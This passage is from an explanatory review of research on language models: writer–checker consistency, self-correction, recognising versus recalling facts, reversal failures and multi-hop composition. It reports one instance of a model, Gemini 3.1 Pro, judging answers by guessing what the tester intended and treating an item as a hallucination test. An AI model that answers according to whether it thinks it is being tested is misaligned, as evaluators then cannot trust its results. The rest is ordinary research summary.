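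The equation task is more worrying, because consistency rose sharply with training while accuracy barely changed. Before training, Alpaca found a correct change to the equation 44.1% of the time and judged equations correctly 97.0% of the time. Half of the requests were for a wrong equation. If those always succeed, accuracy alone predicts a consistency of 70.7%, close to the measured 71.2%. After three rounds of training, the two accuracies were 47.5% and 96.3%, which predict a consistency of 72.0%, but the measured consistency was 97.0%.

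To agree with itself that often while writing so many wrong equations, the trained model must have approved at least 89% of the wrong equations it wrote when asked for right ones. That is hard to reconcile with a checking accuracy of 96.3%, unless Li and colleagues measured checking on different equations. If they did, the training taught the model to approve its own equations in particular.

Size also seems to matter. With Alpaca-7B, consistency on the style task rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but rewriting quality fell from 0.612 to 0.598. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model was too inaccurate at the start for its agreement with itself to be a useful signal.

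### Letting the checker teach the writer

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that some disagreement is harmless. A model asked to name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but it will write the first far more often. The probability that a model writes an answer therefore depends on both how correct the answer is and how common the phrase is.

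To separate the two, they imagine an agent that gives only answers it believes when asked for a right answer, and only answers it disbelieves when asked for a wrong one. For such an agent,

*p*<sub>V</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>) = (*p*<sub>G</sub> / *p*<sub>G′</sub>) · *r*,

where *p*<sub>V</sub> is the probability that it judges an answer correct, *p*<sub>G</sub> the probability of writing that answer when asked for a right one, and *p*<sub>G′</sub> the probability of writing it when asked for a wrong one. The factor *r* compares how readily the agent uses the phrase in the two situations, and they assume it is about 1, which is hard to test.

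Suppose a model writes "heart attack" with probability 0.6 when asked for a right answer and 0.006 when asked for a wrong one, and "myocardial infarction" with probabilities 0.03 and 0.0003. The ratio is 100 for both, so their corrected scores are equal. The checker's scores should be equal too, because the two terms mean the same thing.

This correction closes part of the gap without any training. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) correct and incorrect responses to prompts with detailed instructions, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. The uncorrected writing probability ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time. A version of the correction that needs less computation, which subtracts how likely the text is without a prompt, raised this to 81.0%.

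Their method, FLORA, then uses the checker to train the writer. When the checker clearly prefers one of two responses to the same prompt, FLORA raises the writer's corrected score for that response relative to the other. It also trains in the ordinary way on the correctness labels that some responses have, and drops pairs in which a label contradicts the checker's preference.

On the instruction prompts, the correlation between Gemma 2's writing and checking scores rose from 0.36 to 0.63. On programming exercises, Gemma 4 (31 billion) reached a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best older method. It ranked correct programs above incorrect ones 94.2% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best older method and 72.9% before training. The checkers did not get worse, and on programming they improved by 14 to 17 points.

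It is less clear how much of this comes from agreement. In one of the six combinations of model and task, Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) on programming, ordinary training on labelled responses gave a ranking score of 94.1%, better than FLORA's 88.9%. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a later adaptation of consistency fine-tuning, which cut Gemma 2's correlation on the instruction prompts from 0.36 to 0.01. All the tests rank fixed sets of responses, so they don't show that a trained model's own first answer is more often right.

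### Going back over an answer

A model that checks answers well could also improve its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review, with no outside help. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

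Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the answer key to stop the model from revising an answer once it was right. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% with this help, though the model could not keep itself from changing right answers without the key.

The arithmetic is unforgiving for strong models. If a model is right with probability *p*, repairs a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

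(1 − *p*)*f* − *ps*.

GPT-4 starts at 95.5% accuracy, so correcting every error would add only 4.5 points, and changing one in 21 of its correct answers to a wrong one would cancel that gain. A stronger model therefore has to judge its own answers much more accurately than a weaker one to break even.

The wording of the review request mattered too. When GPT-4 Turbo was simply asked to verify its answer, its accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, is zero. But Huang and colleagues had already used zero temperature and a neutral prompt with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and both models still lost accuracy. The reply tested four models, mostly on one dataset of common-sense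 questions, and reported no error bars.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they can't see them or because the errors are their own. Tsui put the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

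Models often fail to correct an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. The rate of this failure averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one example, the model corrected the user's sum but left its own wrong sum unchanged.

Models using long written reasoning had a small or even negative blind spot. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without such reasoning, recovered from 89.4% of the planted errors with it and 4.5% without it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the second figure to 79.3%. Reasoning training alone had not removed the blind spot, since the same model needed either long reasoning or a prompt such as "Wait" to recover from most of the errors.

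Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction-tuning examples contain almost no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example written by a reasoning model has dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) still treats the mechanism as unexplained. It notes that reinforcement learning improves self-correction, but that this doesn't show why writing an error makes it harder to detect.

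Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem, because they are often mistakes the model would never make. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when Tsui presented those errors as someone else's. They may have been unable to detect the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a fresh session, where its own text looks like outside input. Tsui's figures suggest that this would catch some errors but miss most of them. There is also some evidence that the blind spot is far from total. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), even models without reasoning training could recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

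*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how reasoning models treat their own unforced errors. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, most of them small. They used another language model to find every point where a solution reached an answer, and treated everything after the first answer as reflection. Human checkers reviewed 426 of these points and agreed with 94% of them.

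Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The gain is small, but in 2023 reconsidering an answer had usually lowered accuracy. The 2% also understates the models' ability to correct themselves, because most first answers were presumably right. If 80% were right, a gain of 3 points would mean the model had corrected a net 15% of its wrong answers. The definition of reflection also leaves out any mistake that a model corrects before its first answer.

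In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after either the first or the sixth time an answer appeared. The models trained on the longer solutions, which showed a model repeatedly checking its answer, scored about 4 points higher. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3 points.

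## Why can a model recognise a fact it cannot state?

A model can improve a mathematics answer by redoing the working, but it cannot work out the final score of a 2013 basketball game. Yet a model that fails to give the score when asked may still accept the true score and reject a false one. The best-supported explanation is that a fact has to appear more often in the training data for a model to state it than to recognise it. Experiments in which researchers control the training data support this well. The evidence from commercial models is weaker, because guessing alone could produce much of the measured gap between recognising facts and stating them.

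### Learning an invented fact

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion, and wrote each fact in ten differently worded sentences. They trained finished chat models on these sentences, using one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models for the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and also had them judge right and wrong answers. They asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset any tendency to say yes. They also checked that the training had not taught the models that the invented cure works on malaria.

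All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. Partway through training, a model could judge answers well above chance but state almost none of the facts. Further training usually closed the gap, though Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had one at the end. The larger models learned faster, but differences in training settings may have contributed. Davidson and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model, and only the two Qwen models ended up with the same batch size and learning rate.

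Recognition may also come first because it requires less than knowing the fact. A model that has often seen "Hoibalbali" beside "Blue Striped Axzazari" could accept the pair from familiarity alone. Asking whether Hoibalbali *causes* the disease would test this, but none of the study's question types did this.

Developers usually track training by the loss, which measures how improbable the model rated the text it had to predict. Davidson and colleagues found that the loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, widened and closed. The loss on a word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In a simplified example, if the probability of "Hoibalbali" at the end of the sentence rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the loss on that word falls by 4.6, and if it then rises to 0.9, the loss falls by another 2.2. At 0.1 the model will seldom write the right answer, but it may already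 give that answer a higher probability than any wrong one it is shown. About two-thirds of the fall in loss therefore comes before the model can state the fact reliably, and the loss curve doesn't show when it becomes able to.

### Forgetting and updating

The gap reopened when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed quickly. Recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, and it stayed higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as recall collapsed and kept rising while recognition held steady, so it was a guide only to recall.

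The experiment probably overstates how much a commercial model forgets, because old facts keep appearing in real training data, whereas the invented facts never appeared in the 1,000 sentences.

In a third phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the new sentences, which never stated that the old answer was wrong. Similarly, a news article about a company's new chief executive rarely states that the previous one no longer holds the job.

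Accepting both answers can be reasonable. For example, a disease can have two cures, and a model may have read about one and later about the other. A repeat of the experiment should use only relations that allow a single answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

To look for the same pattern in commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether a song held a given rank in a given week, when it did not. Sometimes the song was a random one from the top ten, and sometimes it had held that rank in a nearby week. The odds of rejecting a song from a nearby week were lower than the odds of rejecting a random one, by about 42% for GPT 5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models did worst on songs from one week away.

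These results may have more to do with dates than with updating. The chart for a past week never changes, so last week's number five does not become false when this week's appears. Gemini 3 Flash also confused the target week with later weeks about as often as with earlier ones, which would be expected if it had trouble placing songs in time. GPT 5.4 confused it with earlier weeks more often than with later ones, which fits somewhat better with the idea that old answers linger.

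The invented facts appeared in cleaner sentences than real facts do, each question about them took a single step to answer, and the models read them only after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues suspect that messier text would produce gaps at least as large. No one has run the same experiment during the pretraining of a large model.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The experiments suggest that a model needs less exposure to a fact to recognise it than to state it. When the model has read very little about the fact, it can do neither. After more exposure it can recognise the fact, and after still more it can do both.

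To look for these regimes in commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used the subject and year of an event as stand-ins for exposure. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The press covers the S&P 500 heavily, while hardly anyone mentions the lottery numbers after the draw. They made false versions by shifting the index by up to 2%, changing scores by up to ten points, and altering two of the five lottery numbers.

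The older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and the recent ones in the third. Share prices reached the third regime earliest, basketball scores reached it later, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. The theory predicts this order, but the year is an imperfect measure of exposure. Davidson and colleagues point out that if developers train on older text first, old facts may also be weaker because the model has had longer to forget them.

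They illustrate the middle regime with a dispute. Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. On games from about that time, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time, and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask the model whether their own score is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives four outcomes:

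| | Model accepts Bob's score (12%) | Model rejects Bob's score (88%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts Alice's score (80%)** | Both accepted: 9.6% | Alice wins: 70.4% |
| **Model rejects Alice's score (20%)** | Bob wins: 2.4% | Neither accepted: 17.6% |

Multiplying is valid only if the model's two verdicts are independent, and they may not be. Even if they aren't, Alice wins between 68% and 80% of the time and Bob at most 12%, so the conclusion is fairly safe.

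Davidson and colleagues describe asking directly for the score as a coin flip. The model does get the score right about half the time, but when it is wrong it will usually name some third score, so Bob would almost never win the argument. Asking for verdicts settles more disputes in Alice's favour (70% against 50%), but also produces a few wrong rulings for Bob.

If Alice and Bob consult different models, they may still disagree. When GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave different answers to a recall question and one of them was right, it was Gemini about 85% of the time. GPT 5.4 was right the other 15% or so, which is often enough to matter. The two models also made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. On share prices, they both accepted the same false value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

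Some verdicts had little to do with memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged two sets of old lottery numbers by guessing what the tester had done. It accepted one set, from 2002, reasoning that such detailed statements usually come from real records. It reasoned that the other set was probably fabricated to test for hallucination.

### How much of the gap is guessing?

The gap that Davidson and colleagues published for these models is recognition accuracy minus recall accuracy, with no allowance for lucky guesses, which only recognition rewards. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the facts, can both state and recognise each one, and guesses on the rest. It will score *k* on recall and (1 + *k*)/2 on recognition. Its published gap will be

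(1 + *k*)/2 − *k* = (1 − *k*)/2,

even though there is no fact it can recognise but not state. The less such a model knows, the wider its gap.

The next table shows the published averages over the three subjects alongside a recognition score corrected for guessing (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1).

| Model | Recall | Recognition (balanced accuracy) | Published gap | Recognition corrected for guessing |
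|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

For every model except Nano, the corrected score is within 0.04 of recall, so on average these models show almost no gap beyond what guessing would produce. This weakens the finding that distillation widens the gap. The smaller, distilled models certainly know less, and they seldom state a fact that the largest model in the family misses, but knowing less would by itself widen the published gap. The comparison also could not isolate distillation, because the models differ in size and Google compresses Flash Lite by storing its parameters at low precision.

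The correction has weaknesses too. It assumes that a model either knows a fact fully or guesses blindly, and that guessing earns 50%. Nano's score of 0.39 suggests the second assumption may be wrong, either because Nano errs systematically or because the scoring is stricter than it seems. Nano also refused many of the recall questions but never refused to judge an answer, so its recall of zero partly reflects a policy of declining to answer.

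An average can also hide a gap in one place when an opposite gap elsewhere offsets it. On the basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 scores 0.68 on recognition, corrected for guessing, and 0.50 on recall. This difference is larger than sampling error would normally produce, so the middle regime does seem to exist in a commercial model, though Davidson and colleagues chose the example to illustrate it.

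### Can a model think its way to a fact?

Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left recall unchanged, at 0.45 for GPT 5.4 and 0.62 for Gemini 3 Flash. In the OpenAI models, the extra reasoning mainly increased the tendency to accept statements, whether true or false. GPT 5.4 Mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true statements and from 46% to 57% for false ones. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts hardly changed.

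*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favourable result for thinking. It tested whether 13 models had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall it. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the missing piece after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it, and as knowing the fact if it could also answer four separate questions about it without that text, two of them in reverse.

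GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. When the models could think first, they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Across the models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they had not stored. The researchers conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

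The definitions of storing and knowing widen the gap between them. A model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it succeeds on four out of four. If a model passed each task 90% of the time and the results were independent, it would count as storing 99% of the facts and knowing 66%. Results on the same fact are surely related, so the real effect is smaller, but part of the recall failure follows from these rules. The rules don't affect the comparison between thinking and not thinking in the same way, since the model gets the same four questions both times.

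The two studies on thinking conflict less than they seem to. Calderon and colleagues compared no thinking with the default amount, while Davidson and colleagues compared a little with somewhat more, and most of the benefit may come from the first few lines of thought. The kind of fact probably matters too. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) give two reasons in *Thinking to recall* why reasoning helps with simple facts: writing gives the model extra steps of computation, and mentioning related facts primes it to retrieve the right one. Someone trying to remember which band first played at a certain club can think of other bands from the same city, but no related facts would help them recall the lottery numbers of August 2002.

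Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that when a model invents an intermediate fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. It concludes that the models do not do their best reasoning about facts by default, and that reinforcement learning rewarding correct recall can improve it. Reasoning training has mostly rewarded mathematics and programming, so rewarding factual recall could plausibly bring further gains.

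Calderon and colleagues also provide some independent support for exposure thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. If less-visited subjects also appear less often in training data, low exposure hurts recall much more than storage.

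Results on Google's Gemma 3 family suggest that scale can open gaps as well as close them. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. But the share it had stored and could not recall grew, peaking at 40% when the model answered without thinking. Larger models store many facts that smaller ones do not, but they cannot recall some of them.

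### When the right answer never comes up

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found no useful gap on facts. They had Qwen-2 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged them. They measured the gap as the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers the model rated highly. The gain was below one percentage point at every size. These were base models, pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

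Filtering would have helped a model far more if it had judged its own answers well. If GPT 5.4 could judge its own basketball scores as accurately as the scores it was shown, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. The Qwen models must have accepted their own wrong answers almost as often as their right ones.

Davidson and colleagues reply that these facts had probably appeared often enough in the Qwen models' training data for the gap to close. That is hard to reconcile with the largest model answering only 41% of the questions correctly. Their explanation holds only if nearly all the other facts were too rare for the model even to recognise. A simpler explanation is that the two studies used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied theirs, while Song and colleagues used ones the model had produced itself and was therefore already prone to give.

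*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile the results. The researchers had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They then measured how often each model ranked a right answer above a wrong one, using either the probability that the model would write the answer or the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. All three models ranked answers better by the second probability, for all four kinds of fact. Chance is 50% on both measures, so guessing cannot explain the gap.

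When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. When asked about each name separately, the model gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being right, so it recognised the right answer but could not reject a wrong one.

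The researchers also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, because on questions like the Volvo one the model wrote only a handful of distinct answers, so there were few wrong ones to outrank. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples, so its judgments don't come entirely from the model.

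Using the classifier to choose among a model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, a gain almost as small as the one Song and colleagues found. Adding the true answer to the list wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, so filtering gained little on these questions partly because the list often lacked the right answer.

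## Can a model reverse and combine the facts it has learned?

A model sometimes cannot recall a fact it has learned when the question reverses it. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B.

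Models also have trouble combining facts. A model may know who directed *Jaws* and when Steven Spielberg was born, yet give the wrong year if it has to answer "When was the director of *Jaws* born?" immediately. In the early experiments, larger models still had trouble both reversing and combining facts. Some newer models are much better at combining them, for reasons that are still unclear.

### Learning a fact in one direction

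Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about them. In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another set of 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set stated its facts in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new questions:

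| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that cannot state a fact may still recognise it, so a score of zero could hide some knowledge. To check, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct name and to a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. None of the twelve runs showed a detectable difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one. Neither the 500-fold increase in model size nor enlarging the training set to 40,000 examples helped. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt.

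The evidence about real people is harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and kept the 1,573 child-parent pairs it identified correctly. Given the parent, GPT-4 named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. But choosing pairs by GPT-4's success in one direction by itself makes the other direction look worse. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, although Meta's Llama models, which had no such training, also found parents more easily than children.

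A larger training set helps only if it contains the fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of words are not enough, because most names are rare. Web pages about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, but few start with her and then mention him. Experiments with invented facts suggest that a model needs a certain amount of exposure to a fact before it can state it, so each direction probably needs its own exposure. Golovneva and colleagues propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names kept whole.

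People also recall sequences such as the alphabet less well backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as large as a drop in accuracy from 97% to zero.

### Is it the word order, the concept or the learned solution?

The simplest explanation for reversal failures is that models learn to predict text from left to right, so they practise getting from A to B and never from B to A. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models instead fail to understand opposite relations, using small models trained from scratch on invented families. A model might read "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A". The question "Who is the son of A?" needs the opposite relation but keeps the order, and with suitable training the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Their accuracy dropped substantially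 when the question started from B and the answer was A, so the difficulty lay in the order rather than the relation. Diffusion models, which do not write from left to right, did not have this problem.

An earlier comparison is consistent with this. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

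Left-to-right training alone does not cause the reversal curse, though. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts that used a single symbol for each person and each relation. The models saw facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one. On reversed questions about the second group, they ranked the right answer first or close to it, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means first every time. The curse arises when the model has to read and write names instead of these symbols.

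Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. The first is inconsistency. A transformer processes text in successive layers, and it forms its representation of a person it reads about in the lower layers but its representation of a person it is about to name in the upper ones. Nothing in its training ensures that the two match, so "Mary Stone" as a subject and "Mary Stone" as an answer may be almost separate people. The second is entanglement. Let *a* and *b* be the representations of two people, and α and β the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. One training step with learning rate η changes *a* by

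Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − η(α·β) ∂*L*/∂*b*,

where *L* is the loss. The first term is the intended lesson about *a*. The second is a lesson about *b* that leaks into *a*, and it grows with the overlap between the patterns, as it might for two people with similar names. To avoid the inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict the representation of the answer instead of its next word. This model could reverse facts, but it got worse as more people shared each first or last name, as the entanglement account predicts. The method also requires knowing in advance where in the network the representations form.

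Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, look instead at which solution training settles on. Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer that stores associations in a matrix, and a simplified version with one married couple shows the idea:

| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes "Alice"** | 0 | *x* |
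| **Writes "Bob"** | 1 | 0 |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fixes one entry of the matrix at 1 and leaves *x*, the entry for the reversed fact, free. Among the matrices that fit the data, gradient descent favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and a rough measure of the matrix's complexity. The norm is 1 + |*x*|, so *x* ends up at 0 and the model never learns the reversed fact.

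Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. These sentences turn both zeros on the diagonal into ones. For *x* between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm becomes √(4 + (1 − *x*)²), which is smallest at *x* = 1, so the simplest solution now includes the reversed fact. On real text, the same method raised the share of reversals that a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters got right from almost zero to 50%.

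These explanations are partly compatible. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" makes the model connect the Alice it reads with the Alice it writes, the connection Wang and Sun think is missing. However, the proof rests on strong assumptions, including that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, and a 50% success rate leaves half of the problem unexplained.

### One concept or two entries?

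A model may get better at reversing facts without forming a single concept of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies remedies for reversal failures that hide some words in a sentence and train the model to restore them. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large, which reads in both directions at once, reversed 86.4% correctly after this training. Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), trained with a left-to-right version of the method, reversed 45.0% correctly. Ordinary training produced almost no correct reversals.

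The gain depended on hiding A during training. When training never hid A, the model never had to produce it, and accuracy on reversals fell to 0% in all three datasets where the researchers could run this test. The models had apparently learned the reversed fact by practising something close to it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states. If a model stored a single fact that it could use in both directions, its states for "A is B" and "B is A" should be close together. They were far apart, and in Gemma, the left-to-right model, the reverse was hard to distinguish from an unrelated fact. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect a characteristic shift from a fact to its reverse. For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish this shift from the shift to an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same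 person. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two entries, one for each direction.

The evidence comes only from small models, the distances are averages over 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns. The tests did not include the sentences about Alice's name. But if the conclusion holds, a model that learns about a company's new chief executive in one direction might keep giving the old answer when asked in the other, and a good score on reversals would not rule this out for facts it learns later.

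### Knowing both steps and failing the whole

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model gets a question wrong when it can answer each step on its own, a conditional error rate like those in earlier sections. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that Press and colleagues found the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

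A model that answers a two-step question immediately must do both steps in a single pass through its layers. To give the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, it must identify Spielberg early enough for later layers to look up his birth year, and those layers must be able to do so. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this process in an eight-layer transformer that they trained on invented facts. The model had identified the middle person by layer 5, but it could take the second step only if that second fact had appeared in another two-step question during training. It could not use facts it had seen only on their own as second steps, because its upper layers had learned only to put into words an answer that the lower layers had already found.

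Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so the model in effect ran through the same layers twice. The second pass could use whatever the first had stored, and the model answered all types of two-step question.

Karmim and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, with facts such as a birthday, an employer and a closest friend, and trained models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters from scratch. Models of all three sizes correctly answered 93% or 94% of questions about a single fact, but 1% of two-step questions about people whose facts had appeared only separately. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised two-step accuracy for those people to as much as 76%, on questions the model had not trained on. For everyone else, two-step accuracy stayed at 1% or 2%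 for all nine formats of added text.

The researchers infer that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal", but their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the claim rests more on argument than on measurement. Real text also constantly combines facts, and the researchers leave open whether that could supply the signal.

Larger pretrained models combine facts from their own training about half of the time. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found success rates of 51% to 55% in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models did much worse with facts added by later training. In Shi's example, a model learns that a person has become a citizen of Japan and is asked, "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" The models could state such new facts 97% to 100% of the time and the second step (here, who Japan's head of state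 is) 86% to 91% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of the combined questions correctly. In many of the errors, they repeated the new fact, answering "Japan" instead of naming a head of state.

Shi's explanation is that training had taught the model to produce "Japan" at the end of its computation, while the second step needs Japan to be represented in the middle layers. In those layers, the model still represented something closer to her old country. Replacing such states with the ones the model has when it reads the new name ("Japan" in the illustration) raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28% to about 54% in one model. A training method that targets these middle-layer states reached 62% to 71% on the two-step questions, with no two-step questions in the training data. However, its training data includes phrases such as "the country of citizenship of"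 the person, which may resemble the first half of the test questions closely enough to inflate its scores.

That result may not contradict the claim that a model must see facts in combination, because Shi's second steps were facts that the models already knew from pretraining, and the models may have seen many of those facts combined in ordinary text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fits this explanation. After training on invented facts, models including GPT-4o could not combine two of them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

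### Current models without written reasoning

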